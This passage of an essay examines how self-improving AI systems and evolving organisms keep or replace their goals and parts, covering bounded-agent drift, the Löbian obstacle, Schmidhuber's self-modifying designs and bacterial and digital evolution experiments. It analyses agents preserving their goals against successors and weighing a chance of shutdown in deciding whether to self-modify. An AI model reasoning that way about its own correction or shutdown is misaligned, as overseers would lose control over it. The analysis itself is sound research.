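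Limits also blur the distinction between goals and mechanisms. Suppose someone offers the chess agent a new goal, to win by the widest possible margin. Trying for wide margins might make it play more accurately and win 65% of its games. By its original goal this is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.65 × 10 = 6.45, so a realistic agent would accept. But it would judge the next offer by its new goal, and that offer might be a reckless style of play that wins 50% of games by enormous margins. If it accepted, it could end up with fewer wins than it started with, although each change looked like an improvement at the time. An agent with perfect foresight would refuse the first offer, but a limited one might not, which is one way the drift in Yudkowsky's default case could happen.

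### How small errors can grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, worked out what happens when the agent is slightly less than perfect. They began with an agent that has accurate knowledge but does not always choose the best action. Whatever it chooses is worth at most ε less than the best option, counting all the discounted future. They then asked how much value its modified self could be losing at step *t*, compared with what the original policy would achieve from the same situation. In the worst case, the expected loss can be as large as

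min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ)),

up to a constant factor. The second quantity is the most that any agent can obtain, so a loss of that size leaves nothing.

With γ = 0.9, the maximum is 10, so an ε of 0.1 is 1% of the maximum. The possible loss grows to about 0.3 by step 11 and about 1 by step 23, and the formula reaches the full 10 by step 45. An agent that had the same ε at every step but could not modify itself would never fall more than 0.1 short.

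A loss of 10 at step 45 counts for only 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or a little under 0.1, when valued from the first step. The agent may therefore choose a successor that becomes useless at step 45 and, by its own discounted measure, make only a small mistake. The damage matters to people who care about the distant future and gave the agent a discount factor only to keep its calculations manageable. A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. With γ = 0.99 and an error that is again 1% of the maximum, the same formula gives a total loss only at step 460.

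Errors of knowledge do not grow in this way. Tětek and colleagues examined agents that optimize perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor. For example, if the utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and this limit is the same at step 45 as at step 1. Such an agent always acts optimally by its own standards, so it never chooses a successor that looks worse by them, and its slightly wrong goal does not get worse. This depends on the error being small in every situation, so the limit does not apply to a goal that is nearly right in ordinary cases but badly wrong in rare ones.

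These are worst cases, and the researchers say that not every such agent would do so badly. A real agent's mistakes might be random, in which case many would be harmless or cancel out. The model also omits any operator who could notice and correct the decline. Still, it shows that a nearly rational agent will not necessarily keep nearly the same goals. The researchers add that knowing about its own unreliability might not help an agent, because the same error would affect its reasoning about that unreliability.

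The result makes the early drift in values that Yudkowsky predicts plausible, but it makes the permanence he predicts later harder to achieve. A self-improving AI would first have to stop making even small mistakes about its successors, or find a way to catch those mistakes.

### Why proof does not settle the matter

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty with using mathematical proof to rule out mistakes. They called it the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

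Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, in some formal system *T*, that the action is safe. Before it builds a faster successor with the same goal and the same rule, it must prove in *T* that building the successor is safe, which requires proving that everything the successor does will be safe.

An AI system can prove that its successor will take an action only if the formal system *T* contains a proof that the action is safe. It must then get from "*T* proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe", a step that is obvious to anyone who trusts *T*. But Löb's theorem (1955) shows that if a formal system that includes basic arithmetic and can reason about its own proofs in the usual way proves "if *S* is provable in this system, then *S* is true" for some statement *S*, then it can already prove *S*.

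The agent can therefore take the missing step only for actions that *T* can already prove safe without it. It could check each of these in advance, but a better successor is meant to handle situations that its predecessor has not worked through. Adding the step to *T* as a general rule would make *T* inconsistent. The rule would have to cover false statements such as 0 = 1, and Löb's theorem would then yield a proof that 0 = 1, from which *T* could prove anything, including that every action is safe.

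An agent can partly avoid this problem by using a stronger system than its successor. If it reasons in *T* plus an axiom that whatever *T* proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses *T* alone. That successor can then approve only something weaker than itself. An agent that starts with *n* such axioms, each stating that whatever the system below it proves is true, can be succeeded *n* times before only *T* is left. Yudkowsky's billion modifications would require a billion axioms, and the AI would be able to prove slightly less after each modification.

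This reasoning applies even if the successor has the same goals and equally good judgment. Strictly, the agent cannot even give this general approval to its own decisions tomorrow, although it will reason exactly as it does today. This suggests that the problem is more a flaw in the rule "act only on proof" than a danger in successors. Present-day self-modifying systems rely on tests, so the theorem does not stop them, but tests allow errors like those that Tětek and colleagues studied.

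An agent doesn't need to trust its successor's proofs in general if it can prove that the new code gives the same output as the old code for every input, only faster. An agent that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial, such as the Gödel machine, could replace a lot of its machinery this way. Replacing the formal system in which it writes its proofs would be much harder, so that system might be among the last components it replaces.

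### Declining to build a successor

An agent that cannot verify that a successor would share its goals might not build one. Some writers on AI risk have argued that a more capable successor with different goals would threaten its predecessor for the same reasons people give for fearing AI more capable than themselves. If so, an agent that wants to keep its goals would also have a reason to keep its old mechanisms.

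Whether an AI delays improving itself would depend on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing that an improved version might not share its goals, and making sure that it does. An AI that recognizes the risk before it can prevent it has a reason to wait, while one that can improve itself before it recognizes the risk may go ahead. Defenders of the argument think an AI is more likely to recognize the risk first, because doing so does not take the advanced research ability needed to improve a modern AI.

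Today's self-modifying coding agents are some evidence against this view. They change their own scaffolds because researchers set them up to do so, and the procedure doesn't require them to consider whether their successors will share their goals. Given enough computing power, a program can also improve by trial and error without any theory of what it is doing. But current scaffold changes carry little risk, so these agents provide little evidence about what a system with long-term goals would do when it had more to lose.

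Even a cautious agent would sometimes accept the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that its prospects are worth 6 if it stays as it is, 8 if it becomes more capable and keeps its goals, and nothing if its successor has other goals. It should make the change if the probability of losing its goals is below 25%. If it also has a 50% chance of being shut down unless it improves, staying as it is becomes worth only 3, and it should accept any risk below 62.5%. Competition from other AIs could have a similar effect. If only a few agents accepted the risk, they would become the most capable, unless the rest could coordinate to stop them.

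The usual reply is that many improvements barely affect goals. An agent could move to faster processors, add memory, attach a calculator or rewrite a slow routine to produce the same answers faster. It could test riskier changes on copies that it runs briefly and then deletes. These steps might make it capable enough to verify deeper changes later. They also fit the claim that a system replaces its mechanisms and keeps its goals, since they are the replacements where goals are easiest to keep.

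However, extra computing power could expose a previously harmless flaw in a goal, even if the goal stays the same. The bug the chess agent found was in the interface from the start, but an agent with little time to search might never have found it.

### Copying a goal and keeping it intact

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that future AI could preserve even complicated goals for millions of years. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. It addresses whether this would be feasible and says little about how likely anyone is to do it.

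Written instructions preserve goals poorly because they leave gaps. For example, nobody can now find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about a dilemma that modern technology created. A stored mind could answer such questions. An institution could keep a copy of an AI that had discussed many difficult cases with the institution's founders, and restart it whenever a new case came up.

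Keeping the stored data intact is the easier part. If a computer stores several copies and takes the majority value of each bit, the chance of an error falls exponentially with the number of copies, provided that damage to one copy is independent of damage to the others. If each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of error, a majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time and a majority of five about 0.001%. The same method works for computations if different pieces of hardware repeat each part. A computation of *w* operations then requires a number of operations proportional to *w* log *w*, which is manageable even when *w* is very large. Storing copies in distant places protects the data against earthquakes and fires, which damage many bits at once.

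Error correction cannot detect goal changes that come from correct processing, because the computer has made no error. An AI that acts in the world has to learn, and if its goals are spread through its habits and intuitions, as they seem to be in people, learning may shift them. Goals also refer to concepts. An AI with the goal of preserving democracy may revise its idea of democracy as it learns more, and then pursue something else under the same name.

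*AGI and Lock-in* therefore proposes ways to limit drift in the institution as a whole, even if individual AIs change:

- The institution could return AIs to a tested state frequently.
- For important decisions it could restart several copies of the original AI, give them the facts in different orders and compare their judgments.
- Where a task takes long experience, as in engineering, copies with less exposure to the new ideas could review every design.
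- A majority vote could remove random drift, though it would fail if the same argument misled all the voters.

An institution that was still worried could avoid the ideas that cause trouble. At the extreme, it could halt philosophical or even technological progress.

These measures protect goals partly by slowing the replacement of mechanisms. Resetting an AI discards what it has learned since its last test, including any better methods it found. The scheme still allows improved AIs, and one suggestion is to make each new system only slightly more capable than the old ones, so that several of the old ones together can check its decisions. But then the old systems and the software they need would have to stay in working order.

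How much of the old design a successor must keep depends on how the goal is stored. If the goal were a short, separate formula, a successor could copy it and discard the rest. Hanson's remark that content implicitly contains values suggests that goals are not so easily separated, and nobody can yet extract a complete statement of a language model's goals from its weights. To preserve its goals exactly, a system built on such a model might have to keep most of the network that contains them.

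## The case that the acceptance rule decides what survives

Hanson explained retention by parts coming to depend on one another, and Yudkowsky explained replacement by a system's ability to redesign itself. A third possibility is that the outcome depends mostly on the test a change must pass, so the same system would keep a part under a strict test and replace it under a lenient one. This view is implicit in three self-improving systems that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed, alone or with colleagues, between the 1990s and 2004. It is an interpretation of his work, because he presented the systems as ways to learn faster or to make optimal changes and did not offer a general theory of which parts survive.

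### Proof before any change

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer whose initial software has two parts. One is an ordinary program for acting in the world, such as a standard learning algorithm. The other searches for mathematical proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The utility function accounts for the time spent on computation, including the search for proofs.

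The proof searcher generates pairs of a replacement program and a proof. It looks for a proof that running the replacement now would yield higher utility than leaving the software as it is. When it finds one, it hands control to the replacement, which can rewrite all of the software, including the proof searcher. The replacement cannot change a few storage areas that the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

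Keeping the current software means continuing to search, so the theorem compares switching now with everything the search might find later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rewrite would delete the proof searcher, preventing any further change. Making it now is worth 100. If the machine waits, there is a 30% chance it will find a rewrite worth 120, and otherwise it will make the first one late, when it is worth only 90. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 90 = 99, so the machine should switch. If the chance is 40%, waiting is worth 102, so the machine keeps the old software for now, although a better program is available.

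Schmidhuber calls the accepted rewrites globally optimal, but this guarantee is relative to the proof searcher the machine starts with. Two machines with different initial searchers could make different rewrites, each optimal from its own starting point, so path dependence is possible even under a rule as demanding as requiring proof.

A Gödel machine ignores any improvement it cannot prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so some useful rewrites may have no proof. Others have proofs too long for the machine's memory or lifetime. In either case the old code keeps running. Every replacement needs a proof, although the machine never had to prove that its original program was any good.

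Some changes are easy to justify because Schmidhuber's Gödel machine only has to prove which of two utilities is higher, without calculating either. For example, it may be obvious that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the change. Schmidhuber expected limited rewrites to be easier to prove useful than total ones. In his example, it is 8 p.m., an agent's fridge is empty, and the shops close at 8:30. The agent can quickly prove that it should leave now, and it can work out the best route later.

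He expected the proof searcher to survive in many cases for similar reasons, though perhaps with faster subroutines or a different order of search. The machine may delete the proof searcher, however, if the best policy in its environment is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible, because it no longer needs it. A Gödel machine might therefore keep much of its original structure for a long time, as Hanson would predict. Dependence between parts would contribute by making large rewrites harder to reason about, but the immediate cause would be the lack of a proof that a rewrite is worth making.

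Schmidhuber also describes a version in which the machine switches as soon as it can prove that the replacement is no worse. If two programs provably have the same utility, the original rule (">") keeps the old one and the relaxed rule ("≥") installs the new one. A machine with the relaxed rule could therefore drift through a long series of equally good designs, while an otherwise identical machine with the original rule would keep the one it had.

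Yampolskiy classed the Gödel machine as a brute-force method, which in theory finds a better program if one exists but needs far too much computation in practice. He classed Schmidhuber's other two designs the same way, although limited versions of both have run on ordinary computers.

### Reward since each change

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) uses a rule that needs no proofs. The success-story algorithm lets a learner change itself, and later undoes the change unless reward has come in faster since.

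The learner's policy is a set of numbers, such as the probability of choosing each possible instruction. Before the learner changes any of them, the algorithm saves the old values on a stack, a store in which the last item to go in is the first to come out. The stack also holds checkpoints, which record the time and the total reward so far. At each evaluation, the algorithm calculates the average reward per unit of time from every checkpoint to the present. If *R*(*t*) is the total reward by time *t*, and the surviving checkpoints are at times *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, the rates must satisfy

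*R*(*t*)/*t* < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₁))/(*t* − *t*₁) < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₂))/(*t* − *t*₂) < …

The rate must rise from the oldest checkpoint to the newest, and every rate must exceed the learner's lifetime average. If the newest checkpoint fails, the algorithm restores the values saved since it was set, deletes it and examines the one before it. Once the sequence passes, the algorithm adds a checkpoint at the current time.

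Suppose that at time 1000 the learner has received a total reward of 100, and that it has checkpoints at times 400 and 700.

| Start of period | Reward by then | Reward since | Time since | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 1000 | 0.100 |
| 400 | 30 | 70 | 600 | 0.117 |
| 700 | 70 | 30 | 300 | 0.100 |

The rate since time 700 is lower than the rate since time 400, so the algorithm undoes the changes made after time 700. The rate since time 400 is 0.117, which is higher than the lifetime rate of 0.100, so the algorithm keeps the changes made between times 400 and 700.

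The newest changes failed because the learner had earned 40 in the 300 steps before them and only 30 in the 300 steps after, even though they did not push the learner below its lifetime average. Each group of changes has to do better than the period just before it, so every success raises the standard for the next change.

The surviving changes can still fail later. If reward slows and the total is only 140 at time 2000, the rate since time 400 is 110/1600, or 0.069, which is below the lifetime rate of 0.070, so the algorithm undoes those changes too. Schmidhuber and colleagues write, "No bias shift is safe forever", using "bias shift" to mean a change of policy.

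However, the stack gives older changes some protection. The algorithm can undo them only after undoing everything newer, and it stops checking if the newest checkpoint passes. A successful recent change therefore protects the older ones beneath it, including any that do nothing useful. This resembles entrenchment, but it comes from the order in which the algorithm checks changes and would occur even if no component depended on any other.

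The researchers tested the success-story algorithm on a learner that searches for programs to steer an agent through a maze. Whenever the learner found a program that reached a goal, it raised the probabilities of the instructions in that program. The maze had seven goals, and the researchers introduced the harder ones gradually over 40 rounds. At the end, 63 modifications were still in force with the algorithm, compared with 996 without it, and the total search took 0.87 million steps instead of 1.82 million. In a second version, the researchers reset the probabilities each time they added a goal. The algorithm then reduced the surviving modifications from 377 to 61 and the search from 1.67 million steps to 1.05 million.

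This is fairly direct evidence for the view, since the learner and the tasks were the same but the number of surviving changes differed by a factor of 6 to 16. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the researchers chose the best learning rate separately for each method. They also report that undoing changes helped the learner move from the fifth goal to the sixth. After it found the shortest program for the fifth goal, its changes had fitted its probabilities so closely to that program that it would have had trouble finding the next one. The algorithm undid some of those changes before the learner reached the sixth goal.

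Keeping old changes had mixed effects even with the algorithm in place. In the first round after each change of goals, the learner that kept its probabilities needed 671,000 steps in total, compared with 984,000 for the one that started afresh. In the last round before each change, it needed 9,920 steps, compared with 6,230. The researchers attribute this to "evolutionary ballast" from earlier solutions. The inherited probabilities helped the learner find an acceptable solution quickly but made the best one harder to reach.

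In another experiment, self-modification was one of the instructions the learner could choose, so it could learn how often to modify itself. It had to compute a series of increasingly complicated formulas. It made about 500,000 changes to its own probabilities, and about 200 were still in force at the end. It modified itself much more often soon after the start than when there was little left to learn.

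### Freezing what has worked

*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) describes a system that solves a series of tasks in a given order. Once a program has solved a task, its code is never changed or deleted. Later programs can run it as a subroutine, or copy it elsewhere in memory and edit the copy.

For each new task, the solver spends half its search time on programs that add instructions to the end of the most recent successful program, which is frozen. It spends the other half on programs that start afresh, and these must solve the new task and all the earlier ones. It tests the extended programs only on the new task, because they cannot fail on the old ones. A program grows only when its execution reaches the end of the code and needs another instruction. This never happens when the frozen program runs on the old tasks, so the added instructions never run there.

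The search stops at the first program that works, whichever half of the search finds it. The old solver therefore stays as the opening of the new one whenever an extension is quicker to find, even if a shorter and cleaner program exists. A fresh program is also at a disadvantage because it must pass every earlier test. If it does, later extensions start from it, and the old solver remains in memory.

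Schmidhuber first trained the system to write strings of up to 30 ones followed by the same number of twos, which took about a third of a day on a personal computer. He then gave it the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Within a few more days, the system found a program that solved every version up to 30 disks, the largest of which takes more than a billion moves. The system had reused code from the number strings to build an opening that changed the probabilities of later instructions, which made the search about a thousand times faster. A rule based only on performance on the current puzzle would have provided no basis for keeping that code.

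Schmidhuber notes that useful pieces of code become harder to find as the store of code grows. He expects much of the knowledge in later programs to be about how to find and use earlier ones. The order of the tasks also matters, and solving a badly chosen series of preparatory tasks can take longer than solving the final task alone.

### What each rule keeps and loses

Under the simplest rule, a system tests a new version against the current one, keeps whichever scores higher and deletes the other. Schmidhuber describes a variant of his solver for optimization problems that comes close to this rule. A new program only has to beat the latest one, but the solver still keeps the old programs in memory.

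| Acceptance rule | What it keeps by mistake | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Old parts whose better replacements it cannot prove | Functions that its axioms or utility function leave out |
| Reward history | Useless changes made alongside useful ones | Useful changes that take too long to pay off |
| Freezing | Obsolete solutions | Search time, as the store fills up |
| Best version only | Flaws in the winning version, and versions that scored well by luck | Weaker versions that could have led to something better |

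Luck can have a large effect on which version survives. Suppose a system tries 100 versions that can each really solve half of all tasks, and tests each on 100 tasks. The luckiest will typically score about 62. If the system keeps that score as the standard to beat, a new version that can solve 58% of tasks has less than one chance in five of replacing the old one on its first test. The old version will usually stay, even though it is worse and nothing else depends on it. Testing both versions on the same new tasks would remove most of the old version's advantage. Retesting would not bring back deleted versions, which is partly why later experiments with coding agents keep archives.

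Schmidhuber gives an example that also distinguishes the other rules. In each trial, an agent opens one of two boxes. In trial *n*, the left box contains 100*n* Swiss francs and the right box contains 2ⁿ, but the agent does not know this. The left box is better up to trial 9, when it holds 900 francs and the right box holds 512. From trial 10 the right box is better, and by trial 20 it holds more than a million francs while the left holds 2,000.

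A system that keeps only the best version and tries the right-hand box in trial 5 will find 32 francs instead of the left-hand box's 500 and reject the change. It will discover its mistake only if it tries the right-hand box again later. A Gödel machine whose axioms include the payoff formulas for both boxes can prove in advance that it should switch at trial 10, without opening the right-hand box. If its axioms contain no information about the boxes, it may find no such proof and stay with the left-hand box.

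Whether the success-story algorithm keeps a change depends on when it evaluates that change. Suppose the learner opens the left box four times, for an average of 250 francs, and then switches to the right one. If the algorithm evaluates the switch after trial 9, the average since the switch is 198 francs, so it undoes the change. If it evaluates after trial 10, the average is 336 francs, so it keeps the change, even though the left box would have paid an average of 750 francs over the same six trials. The algorithm compares the new policy with the learner's past rewards because it cannot observe what the old policy would have earned since the switch. It can therefore keep a harmful change when rewards are rising anyway, or undo a useful one when tasks are getting harder.

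The solver that freezes its solutions would keep the program for opening the left box whatever happened. It could then easily return to the old policy, but it would still have to find out when to do so.

### If the system can change the rule

The main objection to this view is that a capable system might change the acceptance rule itself. The rule would then be one more component to keep or replace, and the system's abilities and goals would explain what survives.

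The Gödel machine can change both its utility function and the kind of theorem it looks for, but only if it first proves that the change is better by the current standard. It would therefore reject a utility function whose only advantage was enormous rewards. Schmidhuber argues that the same proof also covers later changes, because judging whether a rewrite is useful requires considering its effects on all later rewrites. The original rule would then keep its influence even after the machine had deleted it.

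That influence is only as reliable as the axioms and the proofs. Because of the Löbian obstacle, the machine may also keep its old proof system for a long time. Schmidhuber suggests that the machine might replace some axioms with theorems derived from them, which would shorten its proofs but would not let it prove anything it could not prove before. The machine can still add new facts from observation by recording its inputs as theorems.

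The success-story algorithm puts its comparison of rewards outside the policy, where the learner cannot rewrite it, but the learner can influence when the comparison happens. In the self-modifying version, one instruction ends a series of changes and sets how many non-zero rewards must arrive before the next evaluation. This can protect a change that needs time to increase reward, but it can also protect a bad one, because a change that stopped all reward would postpone its own evaluation. Time keeps running during the delay, though, so the reward rate will be very low when the evaluation comes. The learner also cannot reduce the probability of any instruction below 0.001, so it keeps trying alternatives and will occasionally receive a reward by chance.

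In the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, a program can change the probabilities that guide the search for its own next instructions. The solver reverses these changes when it abandons that program. The tests, the freezing and the equal division of time are fixed, which protects the acceptance rule from a capable program but also prevents the solver from improving the rule. The solver would keep giving half its time to extensions of the latest program even if they never succeeded. Schmidhuber suggested using the solver to search for proofs inside a Gödel machine, which could replace the solver, including its frozen code, once it had proved that this was worthwhile.

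Ability still matters under a fixed rule. A better proof searcher can justify replacements that a weaker one cannot, and a better program searcher finds more candidates to test. The maze experiments varied the rule but not the learner's ability, so they cannot show which matters more. If the system can edit the rule, this view is also hard to distinguish from Yudkowsky's. A Gödel machine evaluates a new acceptance rule by its current utility function, just as the realistic agent evaluates a new goal, so the rule would last only as long as it served the goal.

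## What biological evolution shows about entrenched designs

Natural selection is also an acceptance rule, although nobody wrote it and no organism can edit it. A mutation tends to spread if its carriers leave more offspring than their rivals under present conditions. Its future usefulness doesn't count, so, as Yudkowsky points out, evolution rarely finds changes that help only in combination. Biologists know a good deal about what natural selection retains, and in a few cases they have rerun evolution to find out how much the outcome depended on the order of events.

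### Tinkering with inherited parts

The geneticist François Jacob (1977), in *Evolution and Tinkering*, compared natural selection to a tinkerer rather than an engineer. An engineer works from a plan, with materials and machines prepared for the job, while a tinkerer uses whatever is lying around and may turn an old bicycle wheel into a roulette wheel. In a later version, quoted in *Evolution as tinkerer, not engineer*, Jacob added that engineers need not start from an older design. The electric bulb, for example, does not derive from the candle.

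Jacob thought the tinkering was most obvious in molecules. A random string of amino acids has practically no chance of being a working protein, so new proteins come from old ones. Often a mutation duplicates a stretch of DNA. One copy keeps doing the old job, so the other is free to change and occasionally gains a new function. Jacob concluded that most biochemical innovation happened very early. A butterfly and a lion differ less in their chemical components than in how their bodies arrange them, because later evolution mostly changed when and where organisms use the old parts.

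The recurrent laryngeal nerve is a well-known example of a poor layout that persisted. It connects the brain to the larynx, but on the left side it runs down into the chest, passes under the aorta and climbs back up the neck. In a giraffe the detour is several metres long. In fish, the corresponding nerve takes a fairly direct route behind one of the arteries that serve the gills. As the necks of later animals grew longer and the heart moved away from the head, the artery carried the nerve down with it.

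Each small lengthening of the recurrent laryngeal nerve did little harm, whereas a shortcut would have required the embryo to grow the nerve on the other side of the artery that it loops around. The shortcut can work, since a small minority of people have an unusual arrangement of arteries on the right side that lets the nerve run straight to the larynx, usually with no effect on the voice. The detour persists because small, workable changes to a normal embryo seldom lead to the better route.

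### Counting what depends on a part

Hanson applied the idea of entrenchment loosely, to everything from axioms to legal systems. The philosopher William Wimsatt had already defined it more exactly for organisms. Wimsatt and Schank (2004), in *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability*, represent an organism as a network, with an arrow from each part or process to whatever it affects. The generative entrenchment of a part is the number of other parts one can reach from it by following the arrows. Changing a part with higher generative entrenchment can disrupt more of the other parts.

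In the simplest models, the chance that a change is an improvement falls exponentially with the number of parts that depend on the changed part. In a hypothetical case where each dependent part independently has a 95% chance of tolerating a change, the chance that all of them tolerate it is 60% with ten dependents, 8% with 50, and 0.6% with 100.

Wimsatt and Schank tested the idea by altering a simulation by the biologist Stuart Kauffman. Kauffman's simulation had a population of 100 networks, each with 20 genes and 20 connections, and mutations rewired the connections at random. Losing any correct connection was equally harmful. After 1,000 generations the networks had lost about 45% of their correct connections, and Kauffman argued that selection could not maintain a particular design in a large network. Wimsatt and Schank made the harm from losing a connection increase with the number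 of genes downstream of it. The networks still lost about half of their connections, but nearly all the lost connections had few genes downstream.

The simulation assumes that changing a part that many others depend on does more harm, so it is not evidence that this is true of real organisms. It does show that even small differences in harm can be enough for selection to determine which connections survive.

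Real embryos fit the theory only partly. The theory predicts that the earliest stages of development should vary least between related species, because later stages depend on them. In several groups of animals, however, the earliest stages vary more than a stage in the middle. Wimsatt and Schank suggest that their models are too simple because they leave out modularity, duplicate genes and backup mechanisms, all of which reduce dependence on any one part. They also say that if parts become more entrenched as a system grows more complex, it is unclear how complex organisms keep evolving except by adding new parts to old ones.

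### The long wait for citrate

Entrenchment explains why old parts are hard to remove. History may also affect which new parts a lineage acquires, but this is hard to test without repeating evolution from the same starting point.

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from the same ancestor. They live in flasks with a little glucose and plenty of citrate, which this species normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reported that one population had evolved the ability to use citrate by about generation 31,500. After 30 years, no other population had done so, according to *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018).

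The new ability might have needed only a single, extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time in any flask, or it might have needed earlier mutations that only this population had. Lenski's laboratory had regularly frozen samples, so the researchers could revive bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. If one rare mutation was enough, the ability should have been equally likely to appear from every starting point.

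Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. The replay experiments used 270 clones in all and produced 17 citrate-using mutants, which came from 13 clones, all from generation 20,000 or later.

Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, then worked out how the ability arose. The process was tinkering of the kind Jacob described. The bacteria already had a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene was inactive when oxygen was present. A mutation duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters and placed a copy of the gene next to a genetic switch that is active in oxygen.

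The new arrangement was barely useful at first. When the researchers built it into a bacterium from the same population, the bacterium started growing on citrate more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out, and then grew erratically. In the experiment, the researchers move the bacteria to a fresh flask every day, and the arrangement gave an advantage of only about 1% over otherwise identical bacteria. Later mutants carried more copies of it, up to nine in one sequenced genome, and the population grew several-fold.

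The earlier mutations mattered because they changed the effect of this one. Blount and colleagues put many copies of the new arrangement into the original ancestor and into bacteria from three lineages that had coexisted in the flask. All of them could then grow on citrate, but the ancestor and two of the lineages grew poorly. Biologists call such an interaction between mutations epistasis. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* points out that later evolution would not depend on earlier steps in this way if every mutation had the same effect regardless of what came before it.

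In the replays, 8 of 37 clones from the lineage that eventually produced the citrate users could evolve citrate use, compared with 2 of 55 and 2 of 97 from the other two lineages. The researchers infer at least two preparatory mutations, one before the lineages split and one afterwards.

The result is good evidence for path dependence, since identical populations in identical conditions reached different outcomes. It does not show lock-in, as nothing prevents the other eleven populations from evolving the same ability later. How long the ability took to evolve also depended on the conditions. In 2016 Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich obtained citrate-using *E. coli* within 100 generations by selecting for the ability directly. In Lenski's flasks, which received fresh glucose every day, a weak ability to use citrate gave very little advantage. Both the history and the test that a change had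 to pass therefore mattered, as the view based on acceptance rules would predict.

### A receptor that could not easily go back

Going back to an earlier design can be harder than reaching a new one. The glucocorticoid receptor is a protein through which vertebrates respond to cortisol, a stress hormone. Carroll, Ortlund and Thornton (2011), in *Mechanisms for the Evolution of a Derived Function*, report that it and a sister receptor arose when a gene duplicated about 450 million years ago. The sister largely kept the old functions, while the glucocorticoid receptor became less sensitive and more selective. *Bridging non-overlapping reads illuminates high-order epistasis between distal protein sites* attributes the receptor's preference for cortisol to a rare combination of seven mutations, five of which changed the hormones it responds to.

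In 2009 Bridgham, Ortlund and Thornton asked whether evolution could have reversed a receptor's change in hormone preference. They used the genes of living species to infer the sequences of two ancestral receptors, one from before the change and one from after it, then made the proteins and tested their responses to hormones. When they reversed the key mutations in the later receptor, it stopped working altogether. Five other mutations had accumulated between the earlier receptor and the later one. These improved the new function but removed parts of the structure that the old form needed.

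Reversing those five mutations first made the protein no better at its old function, so selection would not have favored the reversals. Evolution could undo the change only through useless or harmful steps. *A novel nuclear receptor subfamily enlightens the origin of heterodimerization* describes this mechanism as an "epistatic ratchet", a series of key mutations that make changes irreversible.

"Irreversible" is too strong outside evolution by small steps. A laboratory that knows all twelve mutations can reverse them together, so the intermediate proteins don't have to work. The result also covers only a return by the same route, and a receptor with the old function might evolve again through different mutations.

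### Digital organisms and the value of simple steps

In these biological cases, researchers have to infer many of the intermediate steps. In 2003, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues avoided this problem in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* by studying computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for computing time. They could record every mutation between the first program and the last.

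Each population of 3,600 programs began as identical copies of a 50-instruction program that could reproduce but do nothing else. A program got extra computing time if it performed any of nine logical operations on 32-bit strings. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Performing EQU multiplied a program's computing time by 32, compared with 2 for the easiest operations.

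| What the researchers rewarded | Populations | Evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine operations | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU, but not one or two of the simpler operations | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tested more programs, an average of about 21 million different ones each, compared with 12 million when all the operations earned a reward. But nothing preserved the simpler operations on which EQU could build. No particular simpler operation was necessary, since each was missing from at least one of the 23 immediate parents of the first programs to perform EQU.

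Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had biased the experiment by choosing a complex function that could be built from simpler functions that were also useful. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such precursors, and that the complex function never evolved in their experiment when the simpler ones were not rewarded.

In one population, researchers took the first program that could perform the logic operation EQU and disabled its instructions one at a time. EQU needed 35 of the program's 60 instructions. Of those 35, 22 also served simpler operations, and eight dated back to the original ancestor. The old instructions had become entrenched in the new function. Yet the mutation that produced EQU and the one just before it each destroyed a simpler operation, though later descendants recovered both. Of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU in their populations,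 20 eliminated at least one operation that the parent program could perform. A lineage can therefore keep old components while losing the functions they once served.

The mutation just before EQU in that population more than halved the program's rate of reproduction. Only two programs ever carried it, but when the researchers reversed it in the successful descendant, EQU disappeared. In three of the 23 populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier. Evolution therefore does not require every step to be an improvement, but each version must survive long enough to produce the next one.

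The researchers also wrote a 19-instruction program for EQU by hand. It could not reproduce, but they could write it without first rewarding simpler operations. In principle, 16 mutations to the ancestor would have been enough to produce EQU, but the evolved lineages took between 51 and 721 steps.

### The genetic code as a frozen accident

The hand-written program is a small example of what foresight can do. Researchers have recently provided a much larger one by changing the genetic code, which is among the most entrenched designs in biology.

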